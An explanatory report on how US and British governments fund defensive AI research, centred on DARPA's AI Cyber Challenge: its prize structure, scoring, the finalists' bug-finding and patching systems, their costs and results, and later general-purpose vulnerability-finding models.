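# Public funding for specialised defensive AI research

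## What defensive AI is and how governments pay for research

Defensive AI is artificial intelligence built or used to protect something, such as software, an electricity grid, public health, or other AI systems. The United States and Britain pay for research on it through defence research agencies, national laboratories and, since 2023, institutes that study the risks of advanced AI. Some of the money goes to purpose-built defensive AI, which engineers design for one protective task, such as finding flaws in software or detecting faked video. The main alternative is a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. Its developer trains it for many tasks, and users then adapt it with instructions and tools. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so models often lose the label within months.

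Purpose-built defensive AI covers two activities. The first is using AI to protect other things, for instance by watching a power company's network for intruders. The second is protecting AI systems themselves, or protecting people from them, for instance with filters that catch attempts to trick a chatbot or monitors that halt an AI agent before it does damage. Formal verification serves both purposes. It is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification, and it covers only what the specification states. Engineers can use it to show that a piece of ordinary software lacks a certain kind of flaw, or that an AI controller never pushes a turbine past a set speed.

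### Where the specialisation sits

Software security is the clearest example of how hard the word "specialised" is to define. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit, and a patch is a change that removes the flaw. A cyber reasoning system autonomously finds vulnerabilities, proves they exist and writes patches. *OSS-CRS* (2026), a paper on reusing such systems, traces the idea to a contest that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research funder, held from 2014 to 2016. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), teams in DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge could not interact with their systems after launching them.

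Suppose a team builds a bug finder around a general-purpose model. The model can read and comment on code but cannot run anything, so the team adds a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, tests and limits. The harness sends the model source code and prompts it to look for flaws. The model finds a suspicious passage and writes an input that should trigger the flaw. The harness runs the program on that input, and if the program crashes, the team has a "proof of vulnerability". The model then drafts a patch. The harness rebuilds the program, tries the crashing input again and runs the program's normal tests to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. If a test fails, the harness sends the error message back to the model for another attempt.

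Real systems are more complex. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) examines a patching task in which the system starts with the full source code, a working proof of the flaw, the code that feeds inputs to the program, and scripts that test its functions. *ATLANTIS* (2025), from a team of university and Samsung researchers, describes a system that combines language models with older techniques, including fuzzing (running a program on many altered inputs until one makes it fail), static analysis (inspecting code without running it) and symbolic execution (working out mathematically which inputs would reach a given line).

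The simple bug finder can use a general-purpose model because all its specialisation is in the harness. A developer could instead train that model further on past vulnerabilities and their patches, or train a new model from scratch that only sorts code into safe and unsafe. Sometimes only the task is specialised, as when an engineer tells a general coding assistant to look for security flaws. People call the result a security tool, but it is hardly purpose-built. Where the specialisation lies affects how much of the funded work remains useful when better models arrive, because engineers can often connect a harness to a newer model, while a model trained for one job has to be trained again.

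A proof of vulnerability is also useful to an attacker, at least until users install the patch. This makes bug finders a dual-use technology, which in discussions of defensive AI means one that is useful for both protection and attack. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) uses the term in its older sense, for technology that suits both civilian and military purposes. Differential technological development, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A bug finder fits that policy only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

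### Who pays

A defence research agency mostly buys research from others. DARPA, part of the US defence department, has no laboratories of its own. Its programme managers serve for a few years, pick a hard problem and hire universities and companies to work on it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) uses much of the same method but is a civilian body under the science department.

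A national laboratory does the research itself, with permanent staff and with equipment too expensive or too dangerous for most universities. The US Department of Energy has 17. Its National Nuclear Security Administration oversees the three that look after nuclear weapons: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. These laboratories hold secret data, so some defensive work would be very hard to do anywhere else.

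A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, even if its name no longer includes the word "safety". Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, became the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same year, and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Safety institutes spend money on their own staff and computing, and may also award grants to outside researchers.

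### How the money reaches researchers

The U.S. Code's *Chapter 301* allows the defence department to carry out research with its own employees, through other agencies, or by contract, grant, cooperative agreement or "other transaction". Prizes and donated technology are further options. These instruments differ in who sets the goal, when the money is paid, who bears the loss if the work fails and who owns the results.

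**Prizes.** The agency chooses the problem and publishes the rules, the prize amount and how it will pick a winner. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, it may not announce a cash prize until Congress has appropriated the full amount or an outside source has committed it in writing. Contestants work at their own expense and risk, and the agency then pays the winners. This is hard on small firms, which must cover salaries before any prize is paid. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions*, a 2020 briefing by Congress's research staff, lists "pay only for success" among the benefits that White House offices saw in prizes, but the service found limited information on whether federal prizes work.

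Winners keep their inventions, because the government cannot gain an interest in a contestant's intellectual property without written consent. An agency can still attach conditions to the money. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024), for a contest with $29.5 million in prizes, required finalists to release their systems as open-source software but exempted earlier inventions and outside commercial products. For a bug finder like the one above, the harness would become public but a commercial model would stay private. The rules also offered some money up front, with $1 million each for up to seven small businesses based on a written concept.

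Under a **research contract**, the government starts paying long before anyone knows the result. DARPA's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2026), a set of training slides, defines a procurement contract as a purchase for the government's direct benefit or use, with a requirement that the government sets. A cost-reimbursement contract covers the contractor's allowable expenses as they arise, so the government bears most of the loss if the research fails, and the contractor has little reason to economise. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor pays for any overrun, and so will try to avoid promising anything uncertain.

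The contractor normally keeps the patent on an invention. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which also covers grants, the government receives a permanent, free licence to use the invention or have others use it on its behalf. In defence contracts, the government's rights to software depend on who paid for its development. If public money paid for all of it, the government gets unlimited rights. If the contractor shared the cost, the government can use the software for its own purposes for five years, or another agreed period, and then gains unlimited rights. The government gets only restricted rights to software that the contractor wrote entirely at private expense.

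The ordinary contracting system puts off many AI companies. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at commercial AI firms and concluded that they saw the defence department as an attractive customer despite the way it buys. They preferred prompt, negotiated contracts that let the work change direction.

**Other transactions** are the main American way around that obstacle. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* traces the name to the 1958 law that founded NASA, which let the agency enter into contracts, leases, cooperative agreements "or other transactions". These agreements are legally binding but exempt from Bayh-Dole and most procurement law, so the parties can negotiate nearly everything, including ownership. The agency sets a broad goal and the company proposes a way to reach it. For the Global Hawk drone, DARPA's only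 firm requirement was a price of $10 million per aircraft.

The government usually pays when the company reaches milestones that the two sides agreed in advance. A milestone is an event that officials can observe, such as a design review or a test, and a written report alone does not qualify. If the company did all the work to prepare for a test and the technology failed, the government should still pay, so it bears much of the technical risk. In a worked example from the slides, the government pays $110 million over 13 milestones in three years, starting with $913,671 for a kickoff and a project plan. Where the milestone prices are fixed, the company receives the agreed sum whatever it has actually spent, so it bears the risk of overspending. A more flexible version lets the two sides adjust later milestones about once a year to match actual costs, under an overall ceiling.

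The rules on sharing costs depend on the agreement's purpose. For research agreements, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* calls for the government to contribute no more than the other parties do, where practicable. Prototype agreements have no such general rule, but they ordinarily need a significant role for a nonprofit research institution or a firm outside the traditional defence industry, a team of small or non-traditional firms, or a one-third contribution from non-federal sources. DARPA's AI Exploration scheme uses small agreements of this kind, each worth $1 million, to pay for a feasibility study and a proof of concept within 18 months. The agency aims to go from idea to the start of work in under 90 days.

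If a prototype succeeds and the agency chose its maker by competition, the government can move to production with the same company without holding another competition. This helps research results move into everyday use, a step called transition that many projects never complete. The flexibility also weakens oversight. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service reported analysts' warnings about this and noted that the department lacked authoritative data for judging how well it used these agreements.

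A grant gives researchers more say in what they study. The funder names a field or a problem, a university or nonprofit proposes a project, and the funder typically awards a fixed sum. DARPA defines a grant as support for a public purpose, rather than a purchase for the government, in which officials do not expect to be substantially involved in the work. If they do expect to be, US law calls it a cooperative agreement. The funder bears the risk, because a recipient who does the work honestly and finds nothing does not normally have to repay the money. The recipient usually owns the results. Publishing advances academic careers, but it may be nobody's job to turn a published method into something a hospital or grid operator can run.

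A core budget funds an institution rather than a particular project. A department agrees priorities with the managers of a laboratory or institute, who choose much of the detailed work. The money covers staff, buildings and computers year after year, whether or not any one project succeeds, so the taxpayer bears all the risk. Core budgets suit secret work, and work with no natural end, such as testing each new AI model. The government generally owns what its employees make on duty, although in the United States their official work carries no copyright. Contractors run most of the US Department of Energy's laboratories and can often keep patents, with the government receiving a licence.

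Companies sometimes give in-kind support, in the form of computing time or model access, instead of money. Each team in the AI Cyber Challenge had $50,000 in model credits, according to *OSS-CRS*. A single system without budget controls could use more than $1,000 an hour, which would exhaust the credits in about two days. The agency still sets the goal, and the support is used up whether or not the project works. DARPA dealt with the supplying companies through cooperative research and development agreements, a type of contract between federal laboratories and industry, and barred those companies from competing. Ownership depends on the terms. In this contest, the teams owned their systems, subject to the open-source rule. The supplier may gain new users and learn how specialists use its product. In-kind contributions are easy to overvalue, and DARPA warns its officials against this when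 a company counts them towards its share of a project.

However a government funds research, a working result does not prove that the public money was necessary. Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the funding. If a company would have built the same bug finder anyway, the funding had no additionality, even if the tool works. Additionality is most likely where markets provide too little protection because its benefits reach people who do not pay for it.

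### What a US budget figure means

American spending figures come from three stages of the budget process, and only the last lets an agency spend. The budget request is what the President asks Congress to provide. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) lists a request of $2.8 billion for AI research of every kind, defensive or not, in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The council published the document in May 2026, a year after the President sent the request to Congress, but it still labels the 2026 figures "requested", the 2025 figures "estimated" and the 2024 figures "actual".

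An authorisation is a law that sets up or continues an agency or programme and defines what it may do. It often names a sum, which can act as a ceiling under congressional rules, but it provides no money, as Saturno explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (2023). An appropriation provides the money by permitting the agency to commit funds and make payments from the Treasury. Congress can appropriate less than the authorised sum, or nothing. It can also fund a programme whose authorisation has expired, because the two-step sequence is based on House and Senate rules, not the Constitution. When a regular appropriation is late, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, which provides interim, or sometimes full-year, funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*.

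The headline value of an agreement can also overstate how much money the government has committed. DARPA values the base agreement for Constellation, a programme that moves cyber research into military use, at $750 million, but officials commit money only through separate project agreements under it.

In Britain, the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time in a spending review, Parliament approves the money each year, and the science department passes a share to bodies such as ARIA and the AI Security Institute. A five-year sum announced by a minister is therefore a plan that a later government can change.

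## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: a prize for systems that find and fix software flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) combined several of these ways of paying for research. DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes between 2023 and 2025, gave part of it to small firms before they had built anything, and ran the contest on models that AI companies donated. It wanted cyber reasoning systems that could handle real open-source software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*. They had the teams' code and the organisers' database, and they call AIxCC the largest competition yet for such systems. Several of them belonged to competing teams, including the winner, and others worked for Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped to run the contest.

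### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to real software

DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. Autonomous systems attacked one another's programs while patching their own. They worked on binaries, the machine code that a computer runs, rather than the source code that people write. The programs ran on an operating system built for the contest. According to Team Atlanta, which later won AIxCC, that operating system had only seven system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to read a file. Linux has several hundred. AIxCC dropped the attacks between competitors and used the source code of real projects in C and Java. It also gave competitors large language models, which nobody had during the earlier contest.

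DARPA announced AIxCC in August 2023, with an open track and a small-business track, according to the competitor lkmidas (2025). In March 2024, seven small firms received $1 million each, including the New York security company Trail of Bits (Trail of Bits, 2024). A semifinal in August 2024 cut the field to seven teams, and DARPA awarded each $2 million (DARPA, 2024). Zhang and colleagues put the starting field at 42 teams, though Trail of Bits (2024) counted 39 in the semifinal.

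| Stage | Date | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| Small-business awards | March 2024 | $1 million to each of seven firms |
| Semifinal | August 2024 | $2 million to each of seven teams |
| Final | August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million |
| Bonus round | August 2025 to March 2026 | $830,000 paid, of $1.4 million available |

The first three rows add up to the $29.5 million, and teams received $21 million of that before the final. This eased the cash-flow problem that prizes cause, but only for teams that had already won money.

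Part of the money came from the health budget. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a civilian agency modelled on DARPA, joined in March 2024 and committed $20 million to prizes and to getting the technology into use. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* explains that the agency's interest was ransomware, which has forced hospitals to turn patients away. The final produced little direct evidence about medical software. Zhang and colleagues class three of the projects in the scored round as healthcare software. The organisers planted no flaws in these projects, and the teams found one real flaw in them.

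DARPA (2025) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in model credits to develop its system, which comes to $1.05 million. Microsoft supplied cloud credits for the semifinal. In the final, the organisers paid for cloud computing, with up to $100,000 per team for development and $85,000 for the scored round. Each team could also spend up to $50,000 on models during the scored round. Microsoft and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, lent experts.

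### How the points worked

The scored round ran for about 143 hours. Organisers sent out 53 tasks, 48 of which counted. The tasks came from 24 open-source projects of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. In a "full scan", a system had 12 hours to search a whole project. In a "delta scan", it had six hours to examine a proposed change for flaws it introduced or exposed. Each scored project came with at least one fuzz target, a small program that feeds inputs into the code under test. A flaw counted only if an input sent through a fuzz target could crash the program.

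The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones. If they had reused old flaws, a language model might have reproduced the answers from its training data. Because the projects were real, a system could also find flaws that nobody had planted, and it scored points for those too.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out four ways to earn points.

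| Submission | Points at full value | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | An input that reliably crashes the program |
| Patch | 6 | A change that removes the flaw and passes the program's normal tests |
| Verdict on a report | 1 | A correct judgement on whether a warning from the organisers is true |
| Linkage | Up to 7, gained or lost | A correct match between the proof, patch and report for one flaw |

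Scores for the first three fell over time. Each score was the full value multiplied by 0.5 + (time left ÷ twice the total time), so a patch was worth 6 points at the start, 4.5 at the halfway mark and 3 at the deadline. Correctly linking a proof to a patch added half of their combined score, and a wrong link subtracted points.

These weights made finding flaws without fixing them a poor strategy. A system that only proved a flaw existed earned 2 points if it did so immediately. If it also patched the flaw immediately and linked the patch to the proof, it earned 12. Even a system that did all three at the last minute earned 6.

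The organisers then multiplied each task's total by an accuracy factor, 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. A team lost almost nothing at 90% accuracy, about 6% of the total at 50%, and about 13% at 40%. Duplicate proofs were not penalised, because extra crashing inputs are useful for testing patches, but duplicate patches counted as inaccurate. An early scoring plan, which OpenSSF described, also had a multiplier for handling many types of flaw in several languages, but the final formula does not include it.

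To pass, a patch had to stop every crashing input that any team or the organisers had found for that flaw, so blocking a single known input wasn't enough. The guide also banned fixes that merely hide a problem. For example, if a program crashed because it released the same piece of memory twice, a system could not "fix" this by deleting every instruction that releases memory. In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had itself proved to exist. DARPA dropped that condition for the final, and three teams tried patching some flaws without a proof.

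### Atlantis and Buttercup

Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits came first and second with very different systems. Atlantis, Team Atlanta's entry, is a group of systems that share as little as possible, so that one can fail without stopping the others. Three of them look for flaws. The first handles any language, relies heavily on language models and does not change how a project is built. The second, for C, inserts tracking code during the build, which gives it more information about how the program runs but is more likely to go wrong. The third looks for patterns typical of Java.

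Once Atlantis has a proof, it can use eight patching agents of different designs, stopping as soon as one produces a patch that passes the usual checks. Team Atlanta reasoned that several specialised agents are easier to build than one that is good at everything. The team also found that a small model, GPT-4o-mini, often beat larger ones at the team's tasks.

Buttercup, from Trail of Bits, follows a fixed sequence of steps and uses language models only where conventional tools fall short. Fuzzers do much of the searching. When they get stuck, a model writes short Python scripts that generate inputs to reach code the fuzzers have missed. Several agents share the patching. One works out the cause of the crash, another gathers the relevant code, a third writes the change, and a fourth studies failed attempts and suggests corrections. Trail of Bits avoided the most expensive reasoning models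 because it believed mid-priced ones would suffice if the problem was broken down well.

Running Buttercup in the final cost $39,600, compared with $103,300 for Atlantis. Trail of Bits (2025) calculated that this came to $181 per point for Buttercup and $263 for Atlantis. Theori, the third-placed team, spent less per point than either, at $151.

Nearly all the specialisation in both systems is in the harness. One exception was Atlantis's version of the open model Llama, which was trained further to pick out code relevant to a patch. Two of the seven teams trained open models for the contest, but only one used the result in the final. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to incentives: further training was costly and uncertain and needed data that was hard to get, whereas prompting a commercial frontier model was predictable. A public programme for specialised security systems therefore mostly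 paid for software built around general-purpose models.

### What the finalists found

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The average patch took 45 minutes. In the semifinal, the competitors had found 22 of 59 flaws and patched 15, taking about two hours per patch.

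DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it to 63. The counts of flaws found and patched did not change, so the success rates rose from 77% to 86% for finding and from 61% to 68% for patching. The old total still appears in some sources, including *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that programme manager Andrew Carney used at the award ceremony. DARPA's corrected announcement makes a smaller error by describing 68% as the share of identified flaws that teams patched. The 43 patched flaws were 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 that teams found.

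The improvement since the semifinal is real but hard to attribute to any one cause. Both the models and the teams' software had got better. The finalists also had far larger budgets, different projects and a rule change that let them patch flaws they had not proved to exist. lkmidas thought neither the team's own system nor the contest's infrastructure was mature at the semifinal.

The totals also combine the results of seven systems working at once, which nobody could have bought as a single product. Atlantis, the best of them, earned points for 43 proofs and 31 patches, counting both real and planted flaws.

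Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the planted flaws were by running ordinary fuzzers on the affected fuzz targets three times, for up to six hours each time. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, so more than half could be found without a language model. The competitors found 22 others that the fuzzers missed, and language models seem to have made the difference. One team, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, solved several of these using only basic fuzzing and language models.

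Many of the 22 could be triggered only by an input in a strict format, such as a PDF file with an embedded form. A fuzzer will almost never produce one by chance, but a language model can read the code and work out the format. Fifteen of the 22 came from delta scans, where the proposed change gave the systems a strong hint about where to look. No system could trigger either of two flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, because this required exact encryption or similar calculations and the models kept making mistakes.

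DARPA counted 18 real flaws, six in C and 12 in Java, for which the teams supplied 11 patches. The project's maintainers had found and fixed one of the 18 in parallel. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, with 12 patched. By either count, every team found at least one. Finding real flaws is better evidence of usefulness than finding planted ones, because nobody put the real ones there for the teams to find.

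### Why teams won or lost

The scores reflect whether a system kept running at least as much as how good its methods were. The figures below come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Team | Points from proofs | Points from patches | Final score | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 | $31,800 |
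| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 | $7,800 |

The organisers released the tasks in seven phases. Buttercup and Theori's system were competitive early on, but Buttercup stopped scoring after the third phase and Theori's system after the fourth, and the logs contain no later activity from either. Atlantis ran to the end and built most of its lead while its closest rivals were down. Lacrosse's system generated more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of computing resources and crashed. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proofs but finished sixth, because a bug in its submission software stopped most of its patches from counting.

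Atlantis failed on every task from one large Java project. Hours before the deadline for the final, Team Atlanta also discovered that its system skipped patching for any file with "fuzz" in its path, a shortcut meant to leave the fuzz targets alone. The organisers had put "ossfuzz" at the start of the projects' names in the last test before the final, so the team feared that Atlantis would patch nothing in the final itself. The team later found that the projects in the final had no such prefix, so the bug would have done no harm.

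Other failures were equally mundane. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, has 47 fuzz targets of 455 megabytes each, enough to fill a system's disks. Another flaw caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems ran the input once and discarded a valid proof. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system which reliably applied basic techniques, such as plain fuzzing and a simple patching agent, would have finished in the top three.

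Trail of Bits took second place ahead of Theori because its submissions were more accurate. Before penalties, Theori had about 227 points and Trail of Bits had 220. Only 44% of Theori's submissions were correct, so it lost 16.3 points and won the third prize of $1.5 million instead of the second prize of $3 million. Theori had taken the riskier course of submitting some patches without a proof, and Team Atlanta credits it with three correct patches made that way. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, could do the same, but the team chose not to use the feature after testing it on its own benchmark.

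This makes the ranking a poor guide to which techniques work best. The Java results are a better guide, because the organisers released nearly all the Java flaws in the first two phases, when most systems were still running. Theori scored highest on these flaws for proofs and Team Atlanta for patches. Testing endurance is still worthwhile for a funder that wants usable tools, because a security system that fails after three days would not help a hospital much.

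### What the results cost

According to Carney's slides, running the scored round cost $359,000 for all seven teams. Of this, $82,000 was spent on 1.9 million queries to language models and the rest on cloud computing. The teams had a budget of $350,000 for models and left most of it unused.

DARPA also announced an average cost of about $152 per "competition task" and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The slides define a task as a successful proof, patch, report verdict or linkage, so one flaw could produce four successes for one team, and more when several teams found it. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues list only about 590 submissions, right and wrong, once duplicates are removed. Duplicate proofs may explain the difference, in which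 case the $152 average is a poor measure of the cost of finding something new.

The cost per distinct flaw is a more useful figure. By DARPA's count, the teams found 54 planted and 18 real flaws, which works out at about $5,000 each. That overstates the cost of using a single system, because seven were searching the same code. Atlantis spent about $2,400 for each flaw it proved, and Buttercup about $1,400. These sums are still modest, but they are roughly 16 and nine times the advertised $152, respectively.

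These figures exclude the $29.5 million in prizes, the cost of developing the systems, and what DARPA spent on its own staff, contractors and events. Spreading the prizes over the 72 flaws would add roughly $410,000 to each. That would be just as misleading in the other direction, because DARPA was paying for reusable systems and its organisers had planted most of the flaws. Whether the prizes were good value depends on what people did with the systems afterwards.

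The bonus round is a better comparison with the bounty market, because it paid only for work on real software. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside $1.4 million, up to $200,000 for each finalist. DARPA vetted the teams' proposals and followed their dealings with the maintainers of each project. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and had earned $830,000. That averages $10,000 per flaw. The outlet also reported a maximum of $10,000 per project, but the total is too high for that limit unless DARPA applied it more narrowly, perhaps to each team's work on each project.

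The government paid several times as much per flaw as the systems had cost to run in the final. The extra money paid for work that the contest had left out, such as writing up a flaw so that a maintainer could act on it, and seeing the fix through. The government left $570,000 of the available money unspent.

### From the contest to everyday use

Four finalists released their systems as open source on the day of the awards, as the competition required, and the rest followed. But a system designed to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a cluster of cloud machines is of little use to a volunteer who maintains a small library. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needed Microsoft's cloud and several other services to start, so the team began work on a version for a single workstation. Trail of Bits had a simpler version of its system, Buttercup, ready immediately. *Buttercup is now open-source!*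 (2025) describes this version as running on an ordinary laptop with an AI budget suited to an individual project.

The systems also need maintenance after the contest, and two winning teams committed part of their prize money to further work, although the rules did not require this. Team Atlanta gave $2 million, half of its prize, to a laboratory at Georgia Tech to continue the research and keep running Atlantis on open-source projects, and OpenAI added a donation and model credits. Trail of Bits committed some of its winnings to maintaining Buttercup, according to OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast on which the foundation has been introducing the finalists' tools to open-source developers. OpenSSF was also one of the contacts that DARPA offered to maintainers who wanted to work with the teams.

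The tools had to be adapted for use outside the contest so that they could find real flaws instead of planted ones, accept messier inputs, and write reports for people instead of data for a scoring program. Trail of Bits has been hunting for flaws in medical devices with the Department of Health and Human Services, and one of its engineers told Cybersecurity Dive that the project had fixed many vulnerabilities. This work is the most direct result so far of ARPA-H's interest in the contest. But the software in such devices usually comes as binaries, and AIxCC used only source code, so the company had to build an entirely new system, carrying over only the team's experience and government contacts.

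Operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the tools. Axios reported that by the time of the awards, the organisers were meeting regularly with more than 40 government agencies. DARPA has since briefed industry councils and introduced the teams to operators, but Theori has signed agreements with fewer than five infrastructure organisations. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that some firms did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and some were keen but could not get permission. He hoped the publicity around Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that also finds vulnerabilities, would make more companies pay attention.

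Infrastructure firms can benefit from AIxCC without signing anything or even knowing about it, because their suppliers use open-source packages in products. A fix to the Linux kernel can eventually reach a pump controller, but only if the supplier issues an update and the owner installs it. Much industrial equipment is old and hard to patch.

The wider government has meanwhile started working on how to handle so many discovered flaws. Its Gold Eagle programme is a clearinghouse meant to coordinate work on vulnerabilities. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought officials had oversold the programme but believed it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

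Theori turned its system into a commercial product called Xint, and in September 2026 DARPA chose Xint to examine the source code and binaries of messaging applications used across the US military. The company's announcement, *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (Business Wire, 2026), does not give the value of the deal. It says that Xint, in a one-hour scan for its application to DARPA, found three flaws that crashed the Android version of the encrypted messenger Signal, and that Signal's developers have since fixed them.

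## Purpose-built bug finders compared with general-purpose models

The AIxCC finalists built their systems around the general-purpose models of 2024 and 2025, which have improved a great deal since. Whether specialised bug finders are still worth paying for depends on whether the money buys a model, a harness, validation or repair. Validation means confirming that a reported flaw is real and that a patch removes it. Repair means getting maintainers to accept a sound patch and users to install it.

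### One model in two harnesses

Zhang and colleagues tested how much a specialised harness adds by running two agents on the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with MultiRetrieval, a small agent that Team Atlanta used as one of its eight patchers. MultiRetrieval has prompts written for patching and a tool that searches code by its structure.

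The researchers tested each agent on the 63 flaws the organisers had planted in the AIxCC final, giving it an input that triggered the flaw and the crash report. Each agent had three runs per flaw and needed to succeed only once. To count as valid, a patch had to build, stop the crash and pass the program's functional tests. Two reviewers then independently checked that it was correct.

MultiRetrieval, a basic specialised harness, did no better than Claude Code, a general-purpose one, and cost nearly twice as much to run. Claude Code validly patched 33 flaws for $120 in model fees, and MultiRetrieval validly patched 31 for $222. Both patched 28 of the same flaws, so together they covered 36.

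Seven competition systems combined patched 16 flaws that both simple agents missed. In the web-server library Mongoose, for instance, the crash report pointed to the wrong file. Both agents patched that file, while some competition systems found the code that needed changing.

One of the simple agents patched nine other flaws that every competition system failed to patch. Most of the competition systems contained patching agents of similar quality, so Zhang and colleagues blame problems such as missing proofs and overloaded schedules. In one Wireshark case, Atlantis included the agent that could write the patch, but it allowed only 30 minutes per flaw, and rebuilding Wireshark took most of that time.

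The two agents had a much easier job than the competition systems, which had to find each flaw before patching it, discard duplicates, and run unattended for six days. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Claude Code could have replaced Atlantis. It also used a model from February 2025. A newer model would probably help both agents, but we can't tell from these results how many of the 16 flaws it would still miss.

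### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

MultiRetrieval, the specialised agent, produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 57 flaws, compared with 53 for Claude Code. Human reviewers then rejected MultiRetrieval's patches for 26 flaws (46%) and Claude Code's for 20 (38%), which left Claude Code ahead by 33 flaws to 31.

Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. When a program looped forever, agents often set an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions. Other patches blocked one way of triggering the flaw but left another, or changed the program's behaviour in ways its tests did not cover. One patch to an image library produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another introduced a memory leak.

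A wrong patch can be worse for a defender than no patch, because the maintainer marks the flaw as fixed and stops looking even though an attacker may still be able to exploit it. A patch that breaks something else also gives hospitals and power companies a reason to delay the next update.

Checking patches properly is expensive. The reviewers spent two person-weeks on it, which would cost thousands of dollars at ordinary salaries, while the model fees for both agents came to $341.

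Some of the specialised systems did well at patching. By the contest's scoring, 84% of Atlantis's patches were correct, as were 79% of those from Trail of Bits' Buttercup. Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate systems had extra checks, such as trying several crashing inputs, fuzzing the patched program, or having a model criticise failed attempts. Shellphish's system, which fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, scored 100%, although it may have attempted easier flaws. Theori's system scored 32% and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain's 23%. The contest's rates are not directly comparable with the reviewers' verdicts.

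### What stronger models changed in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The company did not release the model publicly, arguing that nobody yet had strong enough safeguards against misuse. It instead gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, under a scheme called Project Glasswing.

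According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on two skills separately. One is exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. On an index of about 15 benchmarks, most of which test this skill, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

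Discovery matters more to most defenders, but the evidence on it was weaker. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that could still distinguish between the best models. It looked instead at public vulnerability records from 21 organisations. Entries of high or critical severity were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in model credits, so the rise may partly reflect more searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

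The file-transfer tool curl allows a more controlled comparison because its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five findings, one of which was a real but minor vulnerability. The lead maintainer saw no sign that the model worked at a "higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious.

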